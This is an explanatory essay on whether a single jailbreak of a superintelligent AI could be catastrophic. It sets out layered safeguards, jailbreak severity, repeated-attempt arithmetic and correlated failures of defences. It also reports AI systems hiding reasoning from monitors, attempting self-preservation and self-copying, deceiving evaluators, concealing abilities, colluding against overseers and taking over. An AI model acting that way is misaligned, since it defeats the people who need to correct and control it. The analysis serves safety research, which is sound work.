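# Would a jailbreak of a superintelligent AI be fatal? The single-failure argument and the case against it

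## What a jailbreak is and what "fatal" would mean

A jailbreak is an input, or series of inputs, that gets an AI system to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. A safeguard is any measure against harmful use or behaviour, such as training a model to refuse, filtering its answers, limiting who can use it or monitoring how people use it. Attackers routinely find new jailbreaks, and developers then patch them. Some writers on AI safety hold that this cycle will fail once systems become capable enough, because one successful jailbreak could cause a catastrophe and leave nobody able to patch it. Others answer that a jailbreak would still have to get past layered safeguards, monitoring, physical obstacles and equally capable defenders to cause a disaster.

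The two camps often argue about different things, because "a jailbreak of a superintelligence" can refer to at least three different events and "fatal" to at least three different outcomes. Definitions of "jailbreak" also vary in scope. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, defines jailbreaking as prompting that makes a system produce harmful content. The wider definition above fits the dispute better, since AI systems now also run code, send emails and make purchases, and a jailbreak can lead to harmful actions as well as harmful text.

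### The layers around a deployed model

A request to a commercial AI model usually meets several safeguards in turn. Claude Fable 5 is a convenient example because its developer, Anthropic, has described its safeguards at some length.

Access limits come first because they determine who can send a request at all. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 went to the general public with heavy safeguards, though Anthropic had to suspend it for nearly three weeks that month after a US government order. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

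Requests from people with access then go through a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or outputs and blocks those it rates as dangerous. In a later post, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk work such as developing exploits, low-risk work such as scanning publicly accessible systems, and benign tasks such as debugging. The company wants Fable 5's classifiers to stop all prohibited and high-risk requests. Because classifiers make mistakes, it also set them to stop a large share of the low-risk requests, and it calls this band of probably harmless but blocked requests the "safety margin". When a request is blocked, the user gets a notice and a less capable model answers instead. These blocks cause a good deal of annoyance for people with legitimate work to do.

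Requests that the classifier lets through reach the model, which has learned in training to decline dangerous ones. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training shifts the model towards the kind they rated well. This gives the model a tendency to refuse dangerous requests, but no separate program enforces it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that developers still find it hard to specify the behaviour they want precisely enough for it to hold across the range of real uses.

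While the model works, developers can also watch its internal activity and its chain of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before answering. But correcting a model based on this reasoning may teach it to hide the suspicious steps and still produce the unwanted output. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* states that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

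Next, a classifier checks the output and can catch a harmful answer to a harmless-looking request. For systems that act on a user's behalf, some developers also require the user to confirm a plan before the system carries it out.

Log review comes last, after the system has responded. Anthropic requires that Fable customers' data be kept for 30 days so that it can study and guard against jailbreaks. In a June statement, it conceded that the policy has real downsides with customers. Reviewers cannot retract an answer that someone has already copied, but their work can still lead to a closed account or a better classifier, and it may help the developer notice an attack spread over many innocent-looking requests. Log review is a form of monitoring, the general term for watching a system's use or behaviour, live or afterwards, so that people or programs can intervene.

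Defence in depth means using several safeguards so that safety can survive the failure of some of them. Bengio and colleagues specify in their 2026 glossary that the safeguards should be independent. Five layers protect far better if they fail for unrelated reasons than if the same disguised request can fool them all. A common-cause failure is one event or weakness that defeats several safeguards at once. This is a realistic possibility, since the 2025 update by Bengio and colleagues cites research in which multiple layers were vulnerable to attacks built specifically to break each of them.

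All of this assumes that the developer runs the model on computers it controls. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose numerical parameters are public, and run it without access limits, classifiers or log review. The only safeguards left are those trained into the model, and users have retrained many such models to disable them. In November 2025 the same update put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. If a superintelligence's parameters were ever published or stolen, most of the layers that a jailbreak has to beat would already be gone.

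### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks differ greatly in how much they unblock. Suppose a publisher of detective novels runs a chatbot that must never give away an ending. As a precaution, the publisher also has its classifier block requests for a novel's list of characters.

Suppose an AI is meant to keep the endings of mystery novels secret and, as a safety margin, also withholds less revealing details such as the list of characters. A minor jailbreak gets past the safeguard but gives the reader only the list of characters, not the ending. A narrow jailbreak reveals who committed the murder in one novel, using a trick that works for no other book. A universal jailbreak is a way of asking that works for every novel.

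The terms follow Anthropic, which is concerned with dangerous behaviours, not plots. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific harmful behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of them. A universal jailbreak for cyberattacks need not work for biological weapons, and people reviewing the logs may still notice it. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust, and expects its own models to have many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones.

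Breadth is one of four measures in a draft severity scale that Anthropic is working out with industry partners. The others are how much effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack, how easily an attacker can get the technique, and uplift. Uplift is what an AI system adds to a person's ability to cause harm, compared with the tools they already have. If there is no uplift, the scoring stops and the jailbreak counts as informational.

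Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have rated as serious. The same jailbreak today rates zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. This matters for the dispute about superintelligence because the danger of a jailbreak depends partly on what capabilities everyone else has. An attacker with the only superintelligence in the world gains far more from a jailbreak than an attacker whose targets have had equally capable help for a year.

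### Superintelligence and the systems of late 2026

A superintelligence is an AI system that substantially surpasses the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The breadth is essential because, as Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as 'superintelligence'* points out, a calculator beats people at arithmetic without being more intelligent in any meaningful sense. The label alone has also become poor evidence that a system meets this definition, since President Trump has ordered US federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and the heads of Meta and Tesla have taken up the phrase.

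No AI system is generally accepted as superintelligent, though the strongest are very capable in some areas. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery* reports that in November 2026 two organisations said they were confident in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, that a mathematician at Anthropic had developed with Claude. Elon Musk took the proof to show that superintelligence had arrived, but the AI researcher Yann LeCun objected that machines still cannot learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, as a teenager does. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed threshold for superintelligence. OpenAI still describes it as something the industry is approaching.

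There is no accepted case of anyone jailbreaking a superintelligence, or trying to. The evidence comes from weaker systems, mathematical models, scenarios, and argument, and each needs some extra assumption before it bears on the question.

### Three events under one name

Misuse is harm that a person intends and an AI system helps cause. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer stop or correct an AI system. Either misuse or misalignment can lead to loss of control.

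In the most familiar kind of jailbreak, a person extracts dangerous knowledge from the system, such as a method for making a weapon. The system only produces the text. People must then buy the materials and do the work, which may fail. The output classifier is the developer's last chance to prevent the leak, because a person who has the text can copy it and pass it on. The developer can still repair the safeguard before the next person tries the same jailbreak.

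The case is different when a person uses a jailbreak to make the system pursue a harmful goal by itself. The jailbreak then unblocks a long series of actions, and the person's own lack of skill limits the damage less. But a long series also gives defenders more chances to stop it, because each step may meet a safeguard again and a narrow jailbreak may work for only one step. Anthropic makes a related point in its severity scale, which says that when harm depends on several steps, a broader technique is more likely to cover them all. The person may also be unable to call off a very capable system once it is pursuing the goal, in which case misuse has become loss of control.

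Many of the gravest arguments concern an AI system getting past the safeguards on itself or on another AI, with no human attacker involved. "Jailbreak" fits this only loosely. If one system writes a message that tricks another into dropping its refusals, that is a jailbreak by the definition above, but "escape" or "sabotage" would be a more natural word for a system switching off the program that logs its actions.

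*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that researchers have seen early forms of such behaviour under specific experimental conditions, including attempts by AI systems to preserve themselves and to copy themselves out of a developer's computers. Most writers have misalignment in mind as the cause. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, add that an ordinary malfunction could also lead to loss of control, even if alignment had been solved. Rules about which customers may use a model do little to prevent any of this, because the system is already inside the developer's computers.

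Stix and colleagues found that published definitions of "loss of control" differ on whether control can be regained. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves room for recovery, while other definitions require that there be no clear path to it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption could make people lose control even if no AI gained it. On that view, even a crude attack directed by a person could count if it wrecked the means by which people run their affairs.

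### Three meanings of "fatal"

"Fatal" can mean that many people die, that civilisation collapses and the survivors never recover, or that humans go extinct.

Stix and colleagues come closest to offering a scale for these outcomes. They rated twelve scenarios from the literature by severity (how many people are affected, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), then derived three grades. A "deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can contain it, perhaps with great effort or loss. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, with extinction as the leading example. They say the boundaries are inexact, and they used economic impact as a stand-in for both severity and persistence, so the scale is better for sorting claims than for measuring harm.

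It also omits the middle meaning of "fatal". Stix and colleagues put human disempowerment outside their scope because its nature is so uncertain. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) does consider it, and notes that a permanent loss of control need not bring extinction or even catastrophe. The possibilities it mentions range from dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity, locked in indefinitely. Such a future belongs in the same category as collapse without recovery, though it might begin without any deaths.

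The table shows what would still have to happen after the bypass for each of the three events to be fatal in each of the three senses.

| | Many deaths | Collapse without recovery | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person extracts dangerous knowledge | The person completes the physical work, and the response comes too late | The damage outpaces repair across most of the world | The harm reaches everyone, including remote and forewarned groups |
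| A person sets the system to pursue a harmful goal | The system finishes a long chain of actions before anyone stops it | The system goes on defeating repairs after its first success | The system continues until nobody is left, its own user included |
| An AI system gets past safeguards on itself or another AI | The system's aims or errors lead to lethal harm | People never regain control, whether or not anyone dies | The system has the means to kill everyone and does so |

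Whether a jailbreak counts as fatal depends on whether "fatal" means many deaths or human extinction. Suppose a jailbreak gives a malicious biologist the information he lacked to build a weapon, and a hundred thousand people die. The jailbreak was fatal in the ordinary sense. But governments, hospitals and AI developers would still exist, and they could fix the vulnerability and prepare for another attempt, so there would be a second chance. Evidence that AI helps individual attackers therefore supports the claim about many deaths much more directly than the claim about extinction.

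The reverse can also happen. A misaligned system that escapes its monitoring and cannot be shut down might remove the second chance on its first day but kill nobody for years. Someone who counted only deaths would conclude that the bypass had been harmless. Strong physical barriers to making weapons are a good reply to the fear of the malicious biologist, but they would not address this danger.

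## The argument from a single failure

The argument that one jailbreak of a superintelligence could be fatal has four premises:

1. No safeguard is perfect.
2. People, or AI systems themselves, will make a very large number of attempts to get past the safeguards.
3. A single success releases enough capability to cause a catastrophe.
4. Nobody can undo the catastrophe, so nobody gets to repair the safeguard and try again.

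Premises 1 and 2 make it likely that some attempt will succeed. That is already true of today's chatbots, whose developers patch them and carry on. Premises 3 and 4 would make a success final, and most of the disagreement is about them. Several writers each supplied part of the argument, and not all of them accept the other parts.

### A goal of zero successful attacks

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and a co-author gave an early and blunt version of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016). They write that cybersecurity can settle for reducing the number of successful attacks because the damage is usually tolerable: someone loses money or privacy, occasionally a life, and the defenders do better next time. With a general AI system, they argue, everyone could lose everything at once, so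 the goal has to be zero successful attacks on the safety mechanism.

They also think this goal is out of reach. Their "Fundamental Theorem of Security" is that every security system will eventually fail, and they tell anyone whose system has not failed yet to "just wait longer". They don't expect testing to help much either. Software companies often release a nearly finished product to a few users, who report the faults. They think nobody could safely do this with a superintelligence, and that only one test run would ever be possible.

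Despite its name, the theorem has no proof. Its support comes from historical examples of thieves picking locks, prisoners escaping from the most secure prisons, and hackers getting into networks. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker also give a timeline of 16 AI failures from 1959 to 2016, ten of them in the last two years of that period, and describe the trend as exponential.

The timeline is weak evidence about jailbreaks. Failures in some systems don't show that every system will fail. Thieves have emptied some bank vaults, but many others went out of use without being robbed. The timeline includes only the first failure of each kind, and it doesn't adjust for the growth in the number of AI systems between 1983 and 2016. Its entries vary widely in severity, from a robot that killed a man to a Go program that lost one game. It also leaves out failures that people caused on purpose, such as jailbreaks.

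Yampolskiy and Spellchecker also claim that failure is binary, because people either have a safe and controlled superintelligence or they don't. That is plausible for a misaligned system that has escaped permanently. But jailbreaks vary in scope, and a narrow one may or may not be enough to cause a catastrophe.

### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reaches a similar conclusion, but his argument concerns misalignment and does not depend on an outside attacker. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he argues that developers have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time a system runs at a level of intelligence at which a misaligned system would kill everyone. Developers can learn from the mistakes of weaker systems because people survive them, but nobody would be left to learn from a mistake on the critical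 try.

He gives several reasons why lessons from weaker systems may not carry over. Developers cannot let a system do lethal things and then correct it, so they have to train it in safe conditions and hope that its good behaviour persists in dangerous ones. A more intelligent system also has more options, such as getting onto the internet without permission or building a still smarter system on hacked computers. Some faults may first appear when those options do, or may come back after an early patch seemed to remove them. One fault he expects is that a system will behave well in order to deceive its developers. If deception appears about as early as the average alignment problem, he reasons, around half of the problems will first appear after systems have begun to deceive.

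Yudkowsky would accept a powerful system with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he argues that with present methods and no retries, developers are on course to miss even this standard. He thinks alignment is possible in principle, and that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker rely on a chance of failure that adds up over time, whereas Yudkowsky thinks failure is very likely the first time.

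MIRI's *The Problem*, a later introduction to the institute's views, makes the same case and gives more support for premises 3 and 4. It describes a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed, or about two hundred years of scientific work per week. MIRI grants that technology would not necessarily advance 10,000 times faster, because experiments take time, but expects the system to find ways to need fewer of them. The system would also hide its abilities until it could strike decisively. It could prepare many takeover attempts at once, and only one would have to work. In this version of premise 2, the AI system makes the attempts itself.

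If MIRI is right, a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be fatal even without a jailbreak. A jailbreak would matter mostly if developers had managed to align the superintelligence, because a user might then be able to give it a goal that the developers had kept out.

### A prompt about never being turned off

Stephen Witt, who wrote a history of the chip maker Nvidia, considers that possibility in a New York Times essay, *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World* (2025). He imagines that in one to three years "some lunatic" tells a state-of-the-art AI that its only goal, and its only measure of success, is to avoid being turned off.

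Witt draws on interviews with three people who test AI systems. Leonard Tang runs Haize Labs, a start-up that looks for jailbreaks by sending models millions of malicious prompts. Witt infers from Tang's work that a filter would not stop the imagined prompt for long, because a sufficiently motivated expert would find a way around it. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research found that OpenAI's GPT-5 deceived people more than 20% of the time in one evaluation when he told it that it had only one goal and one measure of success. Sydney Von Arx works at METR, which measures the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Witt infers from her work that a system capable of research projects lasting weeks or months would find some way to stay switched on, whatever the consequences.

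Tang's experience is good evidence that people will keep finding jailbreaks. The 20% figure is harder to apply. In the kind of test Witt describes, an AI adviser to a fictional company has conflicting goals and sometimes tampers with climate data, which is very different from resisting shutdown.

Witt reaches the last inference by extrapolating from task length. On the slower of the two trends that Witt gives, the best systems would sometimes complete eight-hour tasks by late 2026. Systems have improved faster than that. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) already put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May. But METR's tasks are mostly about software, and a system that does well on them may still be unable to stop people from cutting the power to a data centre. Witt also doesn't explain why a system would have to end the world to stay switched on,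 when it might instead copy itself to a rented server.

Tang himself is not worried about runaway superintelligence, and complains that AI is sometimes "too dumb to understand what it's doing". Witt ends by comparing a destructive AI to the nuclear bomb in 1939, when physicists knew it was possible and the question was whether anyone would build it. By that comparison, building the system is the reckless act, and the prompt only triggers it.

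### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A simple formula helps to show where the two sides differ. Let p be the chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards, q the chance that a success ends in catastrophe, and n the number of attempts. Suppose that p and q are the same every time, and that the attempts are independent, so that the result of one tells us nothing about the next. Each attempt then has a chance pq of ending in catastrophe and a chance 1 − pq of ending without one. The chance of getting through all n attempts without a catastrophe is 1 − pq multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one catastrophe is the remainder:

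P = 1 − (1 − pq)^n

With p at one in a million and n at one million, one attempt succeeds on average. If every success is catastrophic (q = 1), P is about 63% rather than 100%, because every attempt may fail. If only one success in a thousand ends in catastrophe (q = 0.001), P is about 0.1%.

A million attempts is not many, because a single testing company sends millions of prompts. The table keeps p at one in a million and increases n.

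| Attempts (n) | Average number of successes | P if q = 1 | P if q = 0.001 | P if q = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 100 million | 100 | almost 100% | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 10 billion | 10,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 1% |

Dividing either p or q by a thousand has the same effect on P. But hardly anyone expects the number of successful jailbreaks to be zero, so the consequences of a success matter most, and the dispute is largely about q.

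The value of q depends on both premise 3 and premise 4. It equals 1 only if every success releases enough capability, someone or something uses that capability to the full, every physical obstacle and every response fails, and the damage is permanent. People who expect a superintelligence to act quickly and decisively will put q close to 1, while those who expect events to unfold slowly, in a world with other capable AI systems, will put it much lower. Even if q is only one in a thousand, 10,000 successes leave almost no chance of avoiding a fatal outcome, so a sceptic needs q to be tiny or the successes to be few.

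The value of q also depends on what counts as a catastrophe, and it will be higher for many deaths than for extinction. The count n should include only attempts that could lead to that outcome. Jailbreaks by testers who report them to the developer, or by teenagers who want a chatbot to swear, add hardly any danger.

Nobody has measured q for a superintelligence, and past jailbreaks are a poor guide to it because they were of weaker systems. If a thousand successful jailbreaks had all carried the same risk and none had led to a catastrophe, that would be fairly good evidence that q was below about 0.3%, since a higher q would give less than a 5% chance of such a clean record. But Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the finding of this year's International AI Safety Report that today's systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control. For that outcome, q has been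 about zero regardless of the safeguards, and it could be much higher for a superintelligence.

Expert estimates don't supply a value for q, because they cover the total danger from AI and q is only one part of it. MIRI quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as giving a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, and on another occasion as putting the existential threat at more than 50%. Axios reports his estimate as between 10% and 20%, along with his remark that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at more than 90% if governments do not respond aggressively.

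### Whether every system eventually fails

The formula keeps p and q constant, and the advice to "just wait longer" depends on a similar assumption. If a system has a 1% risk of failure every year, it has about a 63% chance of failing within a century and over a 99% chance of failing within five centuries.

Now suppose that the risk is 1% in the first year and halves each year after that. The yearly risks of 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on never total more than 2%, so the system will probably never fail, even though it is imperfect every year. Imperfection alone therefore does not make eventual failure certain. If the yearly risks are independent, eventual failure is certain only if their sum grows without limit.

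Even then, failure can be too far off to matter. If the risk were 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, failure would eventually be certain, but the cumulative chance of it would take more than 10^43 years to reach 63%.

Assuming that the risk halves every year is generous. Developers patch weaknesses and defenders get better tools, but attackers get better tools too, and each new model may bring weaknesses that its predecessor lacked. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker predict that failures will become more frequent and more severe as AI becomes more capable. If a yearly risk of 1% doubled each year instead of halving, the chance of failure within seven years would be about 82%. We cannot tell from the history of locks and prisons which of these curves the risk from a superintelligence would follow.

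The formula also wrongly treats each attempt as independent, like a roll of a die. Attempts on one fixed system are related because they all face the same set of weaknesses. Models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that failed once may work the next time, but repeating a hopeless prompt a thousand times is less likely to succeed than trying a thousand different prompts.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a system has no weakness that attackers can find, and a 50% chance that it has one that each attempt has a two-in-a-million chance of finding. The average chance of success per attempt is still one in a million. But the chance of at least one success after a million attempts is 43%, compared with 63% from the formula with q = 1, and it never rises above 50%, no matter how many people try. Each failed attempt is slight evidence that the system has no weakness that attackers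 can find.

Jailbreak attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help attackers. Attackers learn from failed attempts, and once somebody finds a weakness, others can exploit it on every copy of the model until the developer fixes it, so successes tend to come in clusters. A long period without a successful jailbreak is therefore somewhat reassuring about an unchanged system, but much less reassuring about its successor.

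### Whether training can exclude a behaviour

Some researchers have tried to prove limits on safeguards, which would support premise 1 more strongly than history does. The best-known result is in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2023). Within their mathematical framework, if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, there are prompts that bring it out, and longer prompts can make it more likely. Training that makes a behaviour rarer without removing it therefore leaves the model open to attack.

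The proof treats a model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one. Each sentence of a prompt that the bad component is more likely to produce than the good one shifts the mixture toward the bad component. Suppose the bad component starts with a weight of one in a million, and each sentence is twice as likely under the bad component as under the good one. The odds of the bad component then double with every sentence, and after twenty sentences the two components have about equal weight.

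The result depends heavily on its assumptions. A real model has to resemble such a mixture, with components different enough for a prompt to distinguish between them, and the prompt has to be as long as the attack requires. The model must also keep some tendency towards the behaviour, so the result would not apply if developers could remove that tendency completely, for example by keeping the necessary knowledge out of the model. The theorem covers only the model itself, without a classifier to block the prompt or people to notice it.

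Classifiers also have theoretical limits. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) show that for some possible models, no efficient filter can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions that certain problems are too hard to solve with limited computing power. The result is a concern for real systems because a classifier is usually much smaller than the model it protects. However, it shows only that such models can exist, and real models may not be among them.

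In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem to AI and derives limits on how robust security and alignment can be. The theorem shows that no finite set of rules can prove every true mathematical statement. Vassilev defines alignment as processing acceptable prompts and blocking undesirable ones, and security as the ability to withstand attacks meant to force the system out of alignment.

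By this definition, a system that blocks too much also fails. Developers may be able to reduce the danger by accepting that kind of failure, as Anthropic does with Fable 5's safety margin. A filter that blocks everything cannot be bypassed, but nobody would use it. Yudkowsky similarly jokes that a sponge is very safe but will not stop anyone else from building something dangerous.

These theorems are good reasons to doubt that p can ever be exactly zero. They have no bearing on q, and they don't show how large p is, because a prompt can exist without anyone being likely to find it.

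### Learning from earlier failures

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano answered Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he thinks Yudkowsky often conflates this with the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then, which Christiano rejects. Researchers can, for example, build small models of alignment failures and work toward standards for understanding a model's inner workings that they can't yet meet.

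Christiano is more worried that no one will have to use what they learn. People usually solve technical problems because failures force them to. But companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so they may press ahead until it is too late. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions without making the science much harder.

Christiano also rejects the idea that a single failure would quickly lead to doom. He writes that this would happen if someone were magically handed an extraordinarily powerful AI and failed to align it, but he expects weaker systems to come first. By the time an AI could decisively overpower humanity with advanced nanotechnology, he thinks other AI systems would either have killed people in "more boring ways" or have greatly advanced human research. He doubts that a system could hide its abilities for long,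 because developers keep training systems to do impressive things, and that training selects against any system that holds back. He warns that he states most of his disagreements without argument.

If he is right, q is lower than Yudkowsky thinks, because people would already have experience with slightly less dangerous systems when the first dangerous one appeared. But gradual progress does not remove the critical try. At some point there will be a first system with a real chance of taking over, and what developers learned from its predecessors will have to hold for it too.

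How likely test results are to hold in real use depends on what is being tested. Engineers drive heavy lorries onto a new bridge before they open it, and this is good evidence about ordinary traffic because a bridge responds to weight the same way in a test as in use. MIRI compares testing a superintelligence to giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to find out whether they would abuse real power. A misaligned system that recognises a test has a reason to behave well until the test is over.

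Christiano's reply therefore works better for jailbreaks by outsiders than for misalignment. An aligned system has no reason to conceal its weaknesses. Developers can pay people to attack it, fix the weaknesses they find, and see whether the fixes hold up on the next, more capable model. They can do this many times while a successful attack is still survivable. This would give them a fair idea of how p changes as models improve, but a much poorer idea of q, since the earlier models would have been too weak to do the worst damage. Developers would also have to be willing to wait for the results, and Christiano is pessimistic about that.

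Christiano and Yudkowsky agree about the extreme case. Christiano writes that if incredibly powerful unaligned systems were already running on a server farm somewhere, there would be "very little chance" that humanity kept meaningful control over its future.

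## Models of layered defence

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". The chance p that a jailbreak attempt succeeds is the chance that it gets past every safeguard, which depends on how good each safeguard is and whether they fail together. An extra layer can therefore reduce p a great deal or hardly at all.

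### Several fallible barriers

Safety engineers often explain defence in depth with James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model. Each barrier is a slice of cheese, and its holes are the conditions in which it fails. An accident normally happens only if the holes in all the slices line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) applies the model to AI and gives nuclear power as a precedent. A power station needs reliable equipment, but its operators also need ways to detect failures and emergency plans.

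Engineers have good reasons to prefer layered defence to one excellent barrier. A single barrier may have a flaw that nobody knows about, and excellent barriers are expensive to build and hard to test. Showing with 95% confidence that a barrier fails less than 10% of the time takes about 30 trials without a failure, while showing that it fails less than 0.1% of the time takes about 3,000.

If three independent barriers each fail 10% of the time, all three fail together 0.1% of the time (10% × 10% × 10%). Dung and Mai compare a single technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten are independent and a disaster requires all of them to fail, the probability of disaster is one in ten billion.

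These figures assume that an attacker has to beat all the layers in a single attempt and learns nothing from failing. With three layers, a blind attempt succeeds one time in 1,000, so the first success takes 1,000 attempts on average. If the attacker could beat each layer separately and keep the progress, each would take ten attempts on average, for a total of 30. A defence therefore gets the full benefit of multiplication only if it gives no sign of which layer stopped an attempt and forces the attacker to start again each time.

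### Common causes

Barriers are rarely independent. A warehouse may have a smoke alarm, sprinklers and automatic fire doors, but if all three run on mains electricity, one electrical fault can start a fire and disable them all.

If a common cause defeats all three layers together 2% of the time, while each still fails 10% of the time overall, about 2.05% of attempts get through. That is roughly twenty times more than if the layers were independent. Almost all of these failures come from the common cause. In the remaining 98% of cases, each layer fails about 8.2% of the time, so coincidental failures of all three add only about 0.05 percentage points to the total. Testing the layers one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each would still fail 10% of the time.

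Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would reduce the total only to about 2.00%, whereas halving the probability of the common cause would reduce it to about 1.07%. For the same reason, ten mediocre layers are better than one layer with a 1% failure rate only if common causes defeat all ten less than 1% of the time.

Layers can also fail together without sharing any parts, because some cases are hard for all of them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) recounts how software reliability researchers discovered this. Eckhardt and Lee showed mathematically that separately developed programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, and Knight and Leveson then found the effect in 27 independently written programs. For two layers, the chance that both fail is the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance of those rates across cases, which is positive when both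 layers tend to be more likely to fail on the same cases.

In a simple example, half of all dangerous requests are about chemistry and half are about computer networks. Two layers each miss 19% of the chemistry requests and 1% of the network requests, so each misses 10% on average. If their misses are independent within each subject, together they let through 1.81% of these requests, compared with 1% if their misses were independent overall. If the second layer instead misses 1% of the chemistry requests and 19% of the network requests, the pair lets through only 0.19%. As Littlewood and Miller showed, deliberately different layers can do better than independent ones.

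*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured these effects in filters that check what an AI agent is about to do, such as deleting a database. Two AI models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 dangerous actions. If they had failed independently, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2% did. A fixed list of forbidden text patterns missed 13.4% alone and 1.3% when combined with one of the judges, close to the 1.4% that independence would predict. Using judges from different companies did not eliminate the overlap in what they missed.

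Yang also found that improving one layer may not improve the whole stack. Adding rules for cloud computing cut the rule list's misses by a fifth, but a stack combining the list with three judges stopped no more dangerous actions than before, because the judges already caught those that the new rules covered.

The results for the rule list are encouraging but limited. Yang detected no correlation between the rule list's misses and the judges' misses, but could not establish that they were independent. They were clearly less independent on a set of cases from another team. Also, nobody in the experiment adapted their attacks to the filters.

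Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, used attacks that adapted to the defences, though on small, older models. When they attacked six safeguards separately, 47% of the harmful requests got past every one of them. When they attacked the six as a single stack, 57% got through. The best safeguard let through 65% by itself, so the stack was only slightly better, and none of the four pairs they tested did better than its stronger member alone. Refusals of harmless requests also accumulate as layers are added. With a seventh safeguard, the stack refused 83% of harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones.

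### Alignment techniques with shared weaknesses

Dung and Mai ask whether the techniques for aligning AI systems would fail in the same circumstances. They compare seven:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI system rates the answers according to written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger system, in the hope that it will perform better than its supervisor.
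- Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person picks the winner.
- Representation engineering, in which researchers find patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and then strengthen or weaken them.
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions but would not pursue goals.
- Iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, and developers then train those systems on the combined result.

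They consider seven conditions in which a technique might fail. Developers may be unwilling to accept the "safety tax", the extra money or lost performance involved in making a system safe. AI may become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps. Systems may learn early in training to pretend to be aligned, or may collude with each other against their overseers. Training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, may make a system behave badly in many other areas, which is called "emergent misalignment". Judging work may not be much easier than doing it. Systems may also generalise from their alignment training in dangerous ways in new situations.

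In the table, "yes" means that Dung and Mai think the technique is vulnerable to the condition.

| Technique | Safety tax | Extreme or sudden progress | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Judging is hard | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
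| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear* | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no* | no* | no | no | yes |

The asterisks mark three ratings that don't match the written analysis, where Dung and Mai describe the technique as vulnerable.

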